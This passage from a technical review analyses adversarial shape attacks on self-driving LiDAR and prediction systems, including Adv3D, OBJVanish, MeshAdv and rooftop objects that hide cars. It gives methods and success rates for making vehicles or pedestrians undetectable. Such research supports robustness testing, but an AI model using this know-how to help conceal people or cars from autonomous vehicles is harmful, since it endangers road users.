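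Adv3D averages the detection and prediction costs over all the vehicles in the region of interest. The search can therefore succeed without hiding the reshaped car, if the new shape makes the system misjudge another vehicle. In one example on Adv3D's project page, a tiny city car led to poor detection and prediction of a vehicle behind the self-driving one, and the self-driving vehicle then braked hard. If the tiny car was in front, as Adv3D's rule for choosing the car implies, it can't have blocked any beams aimed backwards. The error must then have arisen inside the network, or because the self-driving vehicle was already moving differently.

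### Rebuilding the street

SHIFT3D inserts a car into a recorded scan, which works as long as the sensor stays where it was during the recording. If a simulated vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded one did, its sensor is soon in positions where no scan was recorded. Adv3D therefore needs a model of the street that can produce a scan from any position.

The model follows the method Manivasagam, Wang and colleagues used in *LiDARsim* (2020). They drove through each place about three times, removed everything that moved, and merged the remaining points. They then kept one point in each 4 cm cube and turned it into a small disc facing the same way as the surface around it. For vehicles, they gathered all the points inside a labelled box over 25 seconds and mirrored them along the car's long axis to fill in the side the sensor had not scanned. This produced more than 25,000 objects, including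 a pickup with traffic cones in the back and cars with open boots.

To simulate a scan, a program sends out rays in the pattern of the real sensor and records the first disc each one hits. Real scans had about 10% fewer points than simulated ones, because some reflections are too weak for the sensor to register. Manivasagam and colleagues trained a second network to predict which beams fail to return, using data from real scans such as the strength of the reflection. A car generated by a search has never been scanned, so it has no such data, and its simulated returns are likely to be less realistic than those from a scanned car.

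Adv3D uses the same kind of street model. Its ordinary vehicles come from a library of scanned cars with complete, clean surfaces and purchased CAD models. For each scenario, the program replaces the nearest vehicle in front of the self-driving one and then repeats these steps until the drive ends:

1. Simulate a scan from the self-driving vehicle's current position, with the altered car in the scene.
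2. Run the driving system on the scan to get its detections, predictions, plan and driving command.
3. Add the cost Cₜ to the total.
4. Move the self-driving vehicle as commanded, and move the other vehicles to their next positions.

This is the closed-loop version of the attack. In the open-loop version, the self-driving vehicle follows its recorded path regardless of what the system commands, so the system's mistakes don't affect how the vehicle drives.

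The two versions can diverge quickly. If the system misreads the new shape and brakes at 1 m/s² for one second, the vehicle is 1 m/s slower and, nine seconds later, 9.5 m behind its recorded position. A car 30 m ahead in the recording is now about 40 m ahead and reflects just over half as many beams.

### Choosing the next shape to try

Every trial takes a full simulated drive, so the search has to get as much as possible out of earlier trials. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends Bayesian optimisation for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than 20 variables. Adv3D has five variables, well within that limit, but SHIFT3D has 256.

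The method fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the costs measured so far. For any untried shape x, the model gives a predicted cost μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is large where the search has little information. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the formulas:

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

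Here y is the list of measured costs, and s² is the variance of any noise in them. The matrix K contains the similarity between every pair of tried shapes, and the list k contains the similarity between x and each tried shape. These similarities come from the kernel, a chosen function k(x, x′) that decreases as the two shapes get further apart.

The next shape to try is the one with the highest value of

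μ(x) + √β σ(x)

which is called the upper confidence bound (this β has nothing to do with the one in the detection cost). As Srinivas and colleagues explain, a search that considered only μ would tend to get stuck near the first fairly good shape it found. One that considered only σ would spend trials on reducing uncertainty everywhere, including where high costs are unlikely.

This example of one search step uses invented numbers. Only the length factor varies, there is no noise, and the kernel is exp(−|x − x′|/0.2). The search has tried length factors of 0.9 and 1.1, which gave objective values of 0.2 and 1.0. With this kernel, the prediction for a candidate longer than 1.1 depends only on the trial at 1.1, so the formulas reduce to μ = k × 1.0 and σ² = 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between the candidate and that trial. At 1.15, k is exp(−0.25) = 0.779, which gives μ = 0.779 and σ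 = 0.627. At 1.0, halfway between the two trials, each trial has a weight of 0.443, so μ is 0.443 × (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.532.

| Length factor (invented example) | μ | σ | Bound if √β = 1 | Bound if √β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.532 | 0.680 | 1.21 | 1.89 |
| 1.15 | 0.779 | 0.627 | **1.41** | 2.03 |
| 1.30 | 0.368 | 0.930 | 1.30 | **2.23** |

When √β is 1, the search tries 1.15, close to the best shape so far, but raising √β to 2 makes it try 1.30, where uncertainty is highest. Suppose it tries 1.30 and the drive scores only 0.1. That result also lowers the bound for 1.15 from 2.03 to 1.91, which is still above 1.89, so the search tries 1.15 next. Adv3D uses the same method in five dimensions.

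The kernel sets an assumption about how bumpy the cost is likely to be. Adv3D uses a Matérn kernel, which allows for a rougher function than the common squared exponential kernel does, because the team found that the cost does not change smoothly with the shape. (The example uses the roughest Matérn kernel in common use.) *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar problem in a search that reshaped objects to make a simulated robot drop or misplace them. Performance often went up and down during the search, and barely visible changes could cause complete failure.

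The best evidence for Bayesian optimisation in driving comes from Adv3D's forerunner, *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), which changes how other vehicles move but not their shapes. *AdvSim* compared five search methods on the same driving system, which collided in 8.5% of the unaltered scenarios. Bayesian optimisation raised this to 28.5% with 75 queries per scenario. A genetic algorithm reached 23.3% with 1,600 queries, a method that estimates gradients from repeated queries reached 19.1% with 400, and random search reached 14.7% with 100. These trials took much less computation than Adv3D's because the self-driving vehicle produced a single five-second plan and did not react to anything afterwards. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies the same loop to other scenario settings, also because each simulation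 takes a lot of computation.

### Results on 100 highway scenarios

The Waabi team attacked two driving systems. The first detects vehicles as boxes. The second, which uses the same planner, has no boxes and estimates instead which parts of the road are occupied now and which will be soon. For each system, they optimised one set of shapes in open loop and another in closed loop, and then tested both sets in closed loop. These are the figures from *ADV3D*'s main table:

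| | Original shapes | Optimised in open loop | Optimised in closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First system** | | | |
| AP (%) | 88.2 | 88.3 | 80.1 |
| Recall (%) | 89.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 |
| Error of the best predicted path | 2.14 | 2.08 | 2.40 |
| Lateral acceleration as driven (m/s²) | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.265 |
| Jerk as driven (m/s³) | 0.331 | 0.337 | 0.401 |
| **Second system** | | | |
| AP for occupied areas (%) | 83.1 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
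| Lateral acceleration as driven (m/s²) | 0.263 | 0.279 | 0.308 |
| Jerk as driven (m/s³) | 0.315 | 0.424 | 0.431 |

For the first system, closed-loop optimisation lowered AP by 8.1 points and recall by 4.6. It also made the ride rougher, increasing lateral acceleration by 37% and jerk by 21%. These increases start from very low values, and 0.265 m/s² is less than 3% of gravitational acceleration, though a low average could still include a few violent manoeuvres in otherwise calm drives. The table doesn't report collisions, so it gives no evidence that crashes increased.

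The team concludes from the middle column that open-loop attacks don't carry over to a vehicle that reacts. This looks right for the first system. In the second system, however, the open-loop shapes caused 94% of the increase in jerk that the closed-loop shapes did, even though perception improved slightly. Good perception scores evidently don't guarantee a smooth ride, and a tester who cared mainly about jerk would have lost little by optimising in open loop.

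The comparison also favours the closed-loop shapes. They were chosen for the harm they did in the same simulation that the team then used to test them, while the open-loop shapes were tested in a setting they were not chosen for. A fairer test would start both sets of drives from a slightly different position or speed, to see whether the closed-loop shapes still do harm.

The open-loop shapes had no effect on AP, which is odd because SHIFT3D's shapes kept their low scores in entirely different scenes. A difference in measures may explain this. SHIFT3D's score covers only the inserted car, whereas Adv3D's AP covers all the surrounding vehicles. Much of the objective value in an open-loop search could come from errors about other vehicles at particular moments, and those errors could disappear when the viewpoint changes.

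For the same reason, the 8.1 points don't measure the effect of shape alone. Once the self-driving vehicle brakes or swerves, it scans every other vehicle from a different distance and angle, which can itself change AP. When Wang and colleagues changed only one vehicle's movements in *AdvSim*, AP fell from 81.7 to 72.7 in one of the driving systems they tested. To separate the two effects, the Waabi team could run the detector on the original car along the self-driving vehicle's path from the adversarial drive.

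### One module or all, one car or several

In smaller experiments on ten recorded drives, *ADV3D* compares the full objective with versions that target only detection, only prediction or only planning. It reports that a shape optimised against one module tends to be difficult for that module alone, whereas the full objective produces shapes that are difficult for the whole system. It also tests altering between one and five vehicles at once.

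Only comparisons within a table are safe for these experiments, because the original shapes have an AP of 88.7 in one table and 92.7 in another, even though both tables use the same ten logs. That difference is half the size of the main result.

*AdvSim* reports larger versions of both tests, which alter movements instead of shapes. When Wang and colleagues optimised only for discomfort, the collision rate hardly rose, from 8.5% to 9.0%. Optimising only for collisions raised it to 30.6%, while optimising for everything raised it to 29.5% and also made the ride rougher. The combined objective was therefore a reasonable compromise, though a tester interested only in crashes would do slightly better to leave discomfort out.

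Changing more vehicles did not steadily raise the collision rate. It was 32.0% with one altered vehicle, 33.5% with two and only 26.9% with five, although the system's predictions kept getting worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that plausible movements are harder to find for several vehicles together. Searching for shapes also gets harder with more vehicles. If each vehicle's shape is set by its own five numbers, a search over five vehicles has 25 variables, which is more than Frazier recommends for Bayesian optimisation.

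### One scenario and 746 ordinary vehicles

The team also compared several search methods in a single log. The original vehicle gave an AP of 98.7 there, and these are the lowest results from three of the methods, as *ADV3D* reports them in its table on search algorithms:

| Search | Drives simulated | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 50.3 |
| Random search | 500 | 52.4 |
| Every vehicle in the library | 746 | 52.7 |

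The last row involves no shape model. The team put each of the 746 library vehicles, all existing scans or CAD models, into the scenario in turn. The worst lowered AP by 46.0 points, 95% of the 48.4 points that the optimised shape achieved. Optimising the geometry therefore added at most 2.4 points in this scenario. Even that gap might be an artefact, because the search maximises a combined cost and AP is only part of it. The library could contain a vehicle that lowers AP further but allows a smoother ride.

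This fits the team's other example, a short, wide truck that the detector missed or scored very low. Such a vehicle is strange in its overall proportions, which a person could describe in a few words. Fine geometry seemed to matter more in SHIFT3D, where random codes produced only 13% of the drop. But those were single random changes to cars of fixed size, while the library figure is the worst of 746 vehicles of all sizes.

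A single log can't settle the question, and this one is unusual because its drop in AP is six times the average over the 100 scenarios. It is also suspicious that three such different searches all end with an AP just above 50. One possible explanation is that the region contained only two vehicles for most of the drive and the system never detected the altered one. Recall then could not exceed 50%, and AP would stay near 50 however good the search was. Any unusual vehicle that the system missed completely would score about the same, so we could learn little from the comparison about which method finds the worse shape.

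The number of library vehicles that caused a large drop also matters. If most of the 746 did, the scenario is fragile and the original car was an exception. If only three or four did, the detector has a specific weakness, and an engineer could examine those vehicles to identify it. Repeating the library test in all 100 scenarios would take 74,600 simulated drives, or about 17 days of driving time, which is a lot for a research project but not for a company that tests driving software every day.

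Bayesian optimisation's main practical advantage in this table is speed, since it needed 100 drives and the library search needed 746. The two approaches are also easy to combine, because every library vehicle has a length, a width and a PCA code from which a Gaussian process could predict its cost. The search could use those predictions to choose which existing vehicle to try next. It would probably need far fewer than 746 drives, and the vehicle it found would be plausible because it came from the library.

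## Using text-to-3D generators as the shape space

SHIFT3D and Adv3D can only find adversarial cars because their shape models were trained only on cars. A text-to-3D generator builds objects from written descriptions, so a search that uses one can cover many other things, including people and what they carry. *OBJVanish* (Li et al., October 2025) uses this approach to search for descriptions that generate pedestrians LiDAR detectors miss.

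A text encoder splits the text prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists form the embedding E, which the generator G turns into an object. The embedding replaces DeepSDF's latent code but is far longer. *GAP3D* (2026), a paper on 3D generation, gives a limit of 77 tokens for CLIP, a widely used text encoder. One common version of CLIP uses 768 numbers per token, for a total of 59,136, compared with 256 in SHIFT3D.

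Li and colleagues used LGM as the generator. LGM represents an object as many small, soft-edged blobs in space, and a differentiable renderer converts these blobs into LiDAR points inside an existing scan. The gradient of the detector's score can then flow back through the renderer and the generator to the embedding.

### What makes a pedestrian hard to detect

Before building the search, Li and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to run the pedestrian tests mentioned earlier. They altered the pedestrian models in four ways. Changes to topology and to connectivity masked parts of the body to imitate different kinds of occlusion. Changes to intensity altered the strength of the laser returns but not the geometry. The fourth alteration combined the pedestrian with other objects. They made 50 models of altered single pedestrians and 50 of pedestrians with objects.

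A pedestrian counted as detected if a predicted box had an IoU above 0.5 with the true one. These are the detection rates in percent, averaged over the paper's three scenes:

| Detector | Unchanged | Topology | Connectivity | Intensity | With objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 90.7 | 50.4 | 81.0 | 73.0 | 34.9 |
| IA-SSD | 83.8 | 21.8 | 68.8 | 66.2 | 31.0 |
| SAFDNet | 94.2 | 87.5 | 85.2 | 86.9 | 30.0 |
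| VoxelNeXt | 84.6 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 21.5 |
| HEDNet | 86.9 | 84.1 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 22.2 |
| PDV | 80.4 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 14.1 |
| Average | 86.8 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 71.9 | 25.6 |

Adding objects reduced performance the most for every detector except IA-SSD, which lost more points to changes in topology. Every detector lost at least 7 points when intensity changed, although Li and colleagues mention intensity as a change that leaves some detectors unaffected. Their remark fits topology better, since VoxelNeXt and PDV lost less than half a point when topology changed.

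The intensity results also show that these detectors use the strength of the returns, unlike the detectors in the SHIFT3D experiments. An added object introduces new material as well as new geometry, so some of the large drop in the last column may be due to material rather than shape.

Li and colleagues also found that, for pedestrians with objects, the success rate varied greatly with distance from the vehicle but little with the viewing angle or the vehicle's speed.

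### Choosing words by gradient

Each prompt in *OBJVanish* describes a standing person and adds a verb, an object and a position for the object, which the paper calls a pose. One example is a person "pushing a wheelchair in front of the body". The 7 verbs, 13 objects and 8 poses give 728 possible prompts.

No small step leads from "push" to "carry", so the search blends the embeddings of all the prompts:

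E = Σᵢ wᵢEᵢ

where Eᵢ is the embedding of prompt i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights come from a function called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to a list of adjustable numbers and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1. It can put nearly all the weight on one option, much as if the program had drawn that option at random, yet the weights still have a gradient.

Each prompt's weight is the product of the weights of its verb, object and pose. For example, if there is only one pose, with a weight of 1, the verbs "hold" and "push" have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the objects "box" and "chair" have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then "hold a box" gets 0.72, "hold a chair" 0.18, "push a box" 0.08 and "push a chair" 0.02. These four weights sum to 1.

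The paper's formula is different, perhaps by mistake. It gives each of the three lists 728 entries, one for every complete prompt, so two prompts with the same verb share no entries. If all the entries were equal, the products would sum to only about 1/530,000, and the blended embedding would be almost zero. The program presumably rescales the weights or uses shorter lists.

The search minimises

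L = max(highest score among boxes with an IoU above δ, 0.1)

where δ is, for example, 0.5. Li and colleagues say that the constant 0.1 keeps the gradient flowing when no box matches. It does the opposite, because a constant has a slope of zero. Once every matching box scores below 0.1, the search has no direction left to follow. That does little harm, since by then the detector has almost lost the pedestrian.

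The gradient may contribute little to the search, which runs for 300 steps using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam normally changes a number by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so each adjustable number could move by only about 0.03 over the whole search. But the random noise in Gumbel-softmax differs between two options by more than 1 on average. If the printed learning rate is right, the search is close to drawing prompts at random, and its success may come mainly from which draws it keeps.

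### How much the search adds

The controls give some support to this suspicion. Li and colleagues optimised prompts against PointRCNN in several ways and averaged the success rate over all six detectors. They counted an attack as successful if the detector returned no box or only a box with an IoU below 0.1. The ± figures presumably show the spread between detectors.

| How the prompt was chosen | Success rate (%) |
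|---|---|
| At random | 71.0 ± 6.6 |
| Verb optimised | 62.8 ± 4.7 |
| Verb and object optimised | 77.3 ± 8.8 |
| Verb, object and pose optimised | 87.7 ± 7.9 |
| Embedding changed directly, ignoring the words | 78 ± 11.2 |

Random prompts reached four-fifths of the full method's success rate, whereas in SHIFT3D random codes produced only 13% of the drop in score. Optimising the verb alone did worse than choosing everything at random, which is unexpected because the search is meant to make detection harder. The full method still beat random choice by nearly 17 points, so selecting prompts helps, whether the gain comes from the gradient or from luck.

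Because there are only 728 prompts, Li and colleagues could have used a simpler search: generate an object from every prompt and test them all. This would take fewer than two and a half times as many objects as 300 steps and would not require computing gradients. As with the 746 library vehicles in Adv3D, the results would also show whether failures are common or confined to a few combinations.

### From the simulator to a test field

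Restricting the objects to a pool of 13 made physical tests possible. A generator can produce shapes that don't exist in the real world, and Li and colleagues note that a human-sized shape is difficult and expensive to 3D-print. When the objects come from the pool, a real person and ordinary objects can approximate the generated shape.

The paper does not clearly explain how it matches the generated object to the real ones. The printed formula applies the detector's loss to a difference between text embeddings, but that loss takes boxes and scores as input. The formula also has only one weight per object, which could not specify a position, a rotation and a size.

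For the physical tests, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the detectors on about 5,000 real scans. They then parked a car with a 128-beam LiDAR in a test field. One of the five participants had an adversarial object, and the team tested ten poses as that person walked towards the car.

Success rates in the main setting ranged from 81.6% for PDV to 90.6% for a detector listed in the table as VoxelNet, presumably VoxelNeXt, and averaged 86.5% across the six detectors. The average rose to 93.6% with 32 beams and fell to 78.8% when the person moved sideways instead of straight towards the car. Cloud and walking speed made almost no difference.

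For PointRCNN, success fell from 94.6% in simulation to 84.6% in the field, while the average over all six detectors fell only from 87.7% to 86.5%. The field tests also used a different LiDAR and differently trained detectors, so neither comparison isolates the effect of leaving the simulator. The simulated sensor was modeled on the 64-beam LiDAR used for the KITTI dataset. With 64 beams, the field result for PointRCNN was 85.2%, so the number of beams explains very little of its 10-point loss.

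The field tests also lack a baseline. Li and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed the other four participants, or a person carrying a randomly chosen object from the pool. In simulation, random prompts reached 71.0%, so a random object might have done nearly as well in the field. The results show that these detectors often missed people carrying certain objects, but not how much the search contributed. Ten poses with a parked car are also too few to estimate how often the detectors would miss such people in traffic.

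Li and colleagues softened their claim slightly in the 2026 version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. In the new abstract, they call the objects "effectively invisible" to LiDAR detectors, rather than "truly invisible" as in the 2025 abstract.

### Shape, occlusion or category

*OBJVanish* is an attack through shape in a broad sense, because a LiDAR records the combined outer surface of a person and the wheelchair they are pushing. But an object in front of a person also blocks beams that would have reached the body, whereas SHIFT3D changes the shape of a car that remains fully visible except for its far side.

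Occlusion alone can have a large effect. In a separate CARLA test, Li and colleagues placed plain cubes over different parts of a pedestrian's body, without any text or optimisation. The average success rate ranged from 52% to 80%, depending on the part covered. The 80% rate is higher than the result for random prompts and not far below that of the full method.

The object's category may also change. Detectors learn "pedestrian" from examples in which most people probably carry little, and a person behind a wheelchair may look more like a cyclist or a piece of street furniture. Even a detector that found the person could fail the test, because Li and colleagues don't say whether the true box covers the person alone or the wheelchair too. Suppose that, seen from above, a person takes up 0.6 m by 0.6 m and the wheelchair adds 1 m in front. A box around both has an IoU of 0.36/0.96, or about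 0.38, with a box around the person. That is too low to count as a detection but too high to count as a successful attack.

A good control would put the same object directly behind the person, where it blocks no beams on the body but still changes the combined shape. If detection recovered, occlusion would be the main cause. The distinction matters less for road safety, since people do push wheelchairs and carry boxes, and a car has to stop for them either way, but it matters for fixing the detector. More training examples of people with objects could help with an unfamiliar category, but they can't restore points that the sensor never received.

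### Control, realism and cost

Text prompts give only coarse control over geometry. A tester can make a car 5% longer with Adv3D's five numbers, but can't reliably do so with a prompt. LGM sometimes puts an object far from the position described in the prompt, or builds a figure whose geometry is inconsistent between views. *GAP3D* attributes part of the problem to CLIP, which is weak at capturing how the things in a sentence relate to one another. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a paper on editing 3D shapes, finds that text-to-3D models can produce more varied geometry than their text input can steer, and that generation becomes unstable when the prompt doesn't match the shape.

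A prompt is easier to interpret than a list of 256 numbers, which an engineer has to decode into a shape and look at. An engineer who learns from a prompt that a detector misses people with wheelchairs knows which scans to collect.

Searching inside the generator instead of over its prompts might give finer control. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, did this with Trellis, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. Calculating a gradient through every step takes a lot of computation, and they warn that it can be hard to tell whether such a search has fooled the target or the generator. They therefore predicted the finished object from each noisy stage in a few large jumps and used that prediction to choose the next change.

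The attack by Hu and colleagues succeeded on 92.2% of objects, compared with 45.1% without the prediction. However, the target was an image classifier, ResNet50, and the rate includes only the 21.5% of objects whose unaltered version it recognised. They also kept the coarse structure of each object fixed and changed mainly texture and local detail. When they rendered the objects in other software, the attack was less effective, and the classifier's accuracy on them rose from 7.7% to 20.0%.

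The low accuracy on unaltered objects is a problem because, if a classifier can't recognise most of what the generator makes, we learn little about the classifier from its failure on an optimised object. A car-only shape model largely avoids this problem. The field tests in *OBJVanish* avoid it too, because a car should certainly detect a real person with a real object. On this point, they are more convincing than tests of a SHIFT3D car that exists only in software.

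The methods' computing requirements are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues needed an average of 40 seconds per object on one data-centre GPU. *OBJVanish* uses 300 steps on four GPUs, and each step runs both the generator and the detector. SHIFT3D needs 40 steps per car and scene, with a much smaller shape model. A general generator probably makes sense when a tester doesn't yet know which kinds of object cause detector errors. To explore one kind in detail, a model trained only on that kind gives more control with less computation.

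No work published in 2026 appears to search the internal codes of a large 3D generator for shapes that fool an object detector, although the tools to do so exist. For their traffic-cone attack, Cui and colleagues instead reconstructed one real object from photographs and limited how far its colours and surface could change. They mainly wanted the altered cone to look consistent to cameras and LiDAR over time, because one of the detectors they attacked combines the current scan with nine earlier ones. An attack that searches a generator's codes would need the same consistency to work on such a detector.

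## Comparison with moving mesh vertices or LiDAR points

In early geometric attacks, researchers moved the vertices of an object's mesh until a network made a mistake, or edited the LiDAR points directly. Neither method used a learned shape space, and some of the edited point clouds couldn't come from any solid object.

### Vertex attacks from 2018 to 2020

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues altered objects of uniform colour, so that a network could recognise them only by their outline and shading. They wanted changes that a person would hardly notice, and added a smoothness term to the adversarial loss:

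λ Σᵢ Σ_q |Δvᵢ − Δv_q|²

Here Δvᵢ is the displacement of vertex i, and q runs over its neighbours. If a whole panel moves together, the term is zero inside the panel. If a single vertex moves 10 cm while its six neighbours stay still, it adds 0.12 before weighting by λ, because the sum counts each pair twice.

Their main targets were two image classifiers, not detectors. They rendered objects from seven classes, with 72 combinations of camera and lighting per class, and tried to make the classifiers label them as each of the other six classes. The shape attack succeeded at least 98.6% of the time, even for the hardest target classes. People who saw the altered objects for two seconds still chose the true class over the target class in 99.3% of trials.

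The success rates apply to the exact view used in the search. When Xiao and colleagues optimised a shape on 5 views spread over 60° and tested it on new views in the same range, the success rate was 28%. With 15 views spread over only 15°, it was 79%. In a more realistic renderer, with the same camera and lighting, about 60% of the altered objects still caused some error, but the classifier rarely chose the intended class.

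The vertices that moved most were on sharply curved parts near the camera, where a tiny shift changes the direction the surface faces and therefore its shading. A LiDAR would hardly register such a shift, because it measures distance. The evidence for the detector YOLOv3 is a handful of example images in which a reshaped object makes the detector miss another object in the scene, such as a table, a bicycle or a dog.

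*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to LiDAR a year later. Cao and colleagues first used an evolutionary search, which needs no gradients. Each round adds random Gaussian shifts to the vertices to create a new population of shapes, according to the survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Their stronger attack, LiDAR-Adv, follows gradients through a simulated LiDAR and a smoothed version of the detector's input features, with extra loss terms to keep the surface smooth. The survey reports that the detector missed the resulting objects 71% of the time.

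Cao and colleagues tested their objects on Baidu's Apollo driving software and report that it was vulnerable to them. They also 3D-printed the objects and tested them with LiDAR-equipped cars.

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, put an object on the roof of a car and tried to hide the car from the detector. They optimised one object to work on any vehicle, whereas SHIFT3D and Adv3D search for a new shape in each scene. The object hid vehicles with a success rate of 80%. They argue that this could happen without an attacker, since people carry furniture and sports equipment on their car roofs.

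Cheng and colleagues, who reproduced the attack in 2025, list its settings. The mesh starts as a sphere with 162 vertices and 320 triangles, scaled by 0.7 m horizontally and 0.5 m vertically. The object as a whole may shift by at most 10 cm along the roof. The detection loss is the one SHIFT3D later used, with each box weighted by its overlap with the true box. The smoothness term differs from the one in *MeshAdv*:

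λ Σᵢ |vᵢ − average of the neighbours of vertex i|²

This penalty compares positions instead of displacements, so it also penalises sharp edges in the original shape. It would work poorly for a car, which has many intended edges, but it does little harm to a sphere.

The smoothness term is very weak because its weight λ is only 0.001. Suppose one vertex on a flat patch rises 10 cm above its six neighbours. With lengths in metres, the vertex itself contributes 0.01, and the changes in its neighbours' averages bring the sum to about 0.0117. Multiplied by λ, this adds about 0.00001 to the loss, while a single confident box on the car can add more than 1. Even a very small gain against the detector therefore outweighs the penalty for a spike. The limits on overall size probably do more to control the object than the smoothness term does. Cheng and colleagues conclude that neither kind of constraint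 captures physical feasibility well.

### Why dents get lost between the beams

A mesh that works in simulation may look different to a real sensor. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (*AE-Morpher*, 2024) compared the point clouds that attackers intended with those that a LiDAR recorded, and often found large differences. They attribute these to sparse beams combined with scattered changes to the mesh. The search moves individual vertices, but most beams hit the faces between them. On a spiky surface, a small shift in where a beam lands can also change the measured distance considerably.

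At 50 m, a whole row of vertices on the rooftop sphere can fall between two rows of LiDAR beams. The vertices are roughly 20 cm apart. The 64-beam sensor that Cheng and colleagues simulate has about 0.4° between its rows, which is 14 cm at 20 m and 35 cm at 50 m. Zhu and colleagues give 0.2° between beams as an example, which leaves gaps of 17.5 cm at 50 m.

This explanation fits some attacks better than others. If an attacker first designs a set of points and then builds an object around them, the scan loses much of the design when LiDAR beams miss the vertices. Tu and colleagues cast simulated beams at the object's faces during their search, so their object doesn't depend on beams hitting its vertices. It could still depend on exactly where the simulated beams landed.

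*AE-Morpher* addresses this problem without changing the original search. It identifies the vertices that matter most to the attack, replaces the surface around them with larger flat faces, and removes the rest. On average, this raised the success rate by 38.64% and reduced the object's projected area by 67.59%. In simulation, the rebuilt objects hid a car up to 91.1% of the time as the LiDAR approached from 20 m away. In real-world tests over 12 m of motion, the average success rate was 71.4%.

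Sparse beams should affect shapes from a learned shape space less, because a change in the code usually alters a large part of the body. With beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, about 450 of them hit the side of a car 4.5 m long and 1 m high at 20 m, but only about four hit a dent 20 cm across. The SHIFT3D shapes kept lower scores than ordinary cars when Chen and colleagues moved them to other scenes, where the beams hit them in different places. That is consistent with the argument, though nobody seems to have directly compared how sparse beams affect vertex attacks and latent attacks.

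### How much a plain sphere achieves

An object on a car's roof might confuse a detector whatever its shape. Cheng and colleagues tested this by putting a plain sphere on the same cars, using the KITTI driving dataset and five detectors. They set the return strength of every point to zero so that only geometry could matter. The table gives the relative fall in AP in percent, with overlap measured either from above or in three dimensions. "New attack" is one of their own two versions of the attack, which used a different loss and plain gradient descent.

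| Detector | Sphere, above | Tu et al., above | New attack, above | Sphere, 3D | Tu et al., 3D | New attack, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 36.3 | 44.0 |
| PointRCNN | 10.2 | 15.5 | 23.9 | 15.3 | 22.4 | 35.2 |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5 | 2.3 | 14.0 | 21.5 | 7.0 | 32.0 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2 | 13.1 | 15.0 | 11.2 | 21.5 | 29.8 |
| SECOND | 1.3 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 17.5 |

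The reproduced attack of Tu and colleagues beat the sphere on four detectors but did worse than it on PV-RCNN. None of its figures is near 80%, but they measure the fall in AP, whereas the 80% is the share of cars that disappeared. The comparison with the new attack is somewhat unfair because Cheng and colleagues tuned the step size of their own attack for each detector but ran the older one with its original settings.

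The sphere has a much larger effect in three dimensions than from above, possibly because the detector includes it in the car's box. If an otherwise correct box around a 1.5 m high car is 0.7 m too tall, its 3D IoU is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, which fails the 0.7 threshold, but the box still matches perfectly from above. In that case the detector has found the car and misjudged its height, which is much less dangerous than missing it. The columns measured from above are therefore better evidence of hidden cars, and optimisation makes a clearer difference in them. For PointPillars, the new attack caused more than three times as much loss as the sphere.

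The advantage nearly vanished when the same objects were placed in scans from the CARLA simulator. The search did not improve on the sphere for PV-RCNN, Voxel R-CNN and SECOND. The sphere reduced their 3D AP by 41.2%, 32.0% and 47.0% respectively, and the new attack reduced it by 38.7%, 32.0% and 46.1%. Optimisation clearly increased the reduction only for PointRCNN, from 48.3% to 56.3%. The published table has no figure for the sphere on PointPillars.

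In another test, PointPillars had to detect a car in four driving situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. Its AP across the four averaged 0.59 with nothing on the roof, 0.51 with the sphere, 0.48 with the object of Tu and colleagues and 0.34 with the new attack. When Gaussian noise was added to the simulated scans, AP rose to 0.66 with nothing on the roof but fell to 0.36 with the sphere and 0.22 with the new attack. The rise is odd, because noise made an ordinary car easier to detect, and it suggests that the clean scans were unlike the detector's training scans.

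Cheng and colleagues found no clear relation between an object's smoothness or volume and its success against the detector it was designed for. Against other detectors, objects with a larger area seen from above worked better.

In SHIFT3D, random codes produced only 13% of the drop. The rooftop sphere often had more than half the optimised object's effect, so the rooftop figures are harder to attribute to a particular shape.

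### Vertex shifts and latent codes in the same drive

*ADV3D* compares the two kinds of search directly. In one simulated drive, the team replaced the car ahead with a mesh of 252 vertices and 500 triangles, which they obtained by decoding their shape model's average car. A black-box search then moved the vertices, with a limit on how far each coordinate could change:

| Shape of the car ahead | AP (%) | Recall (%) | Error of the best predicted path | Shape divergence |
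|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 99.6 | 4.70 | – |
| Vertices moved up to 5 cm | 98.7 | 99.6 | 5.07 | 0.061 |
| Up to 10 cm | 98.7 | 99.6 | 5.73 | 0.125 |
| Up to 20 cm | 98.7 | 99.6 | 5.78 | 0.285 |
| Up to 50 cm | 80.2 | 83.0 | 6.00 | 0.688 |
| Up to 1 m | 46.6 | 49.8 | 7.20 | 0.796 |
| Latent search | 50.3 | 55.8 | 7.87 | 0.175 |

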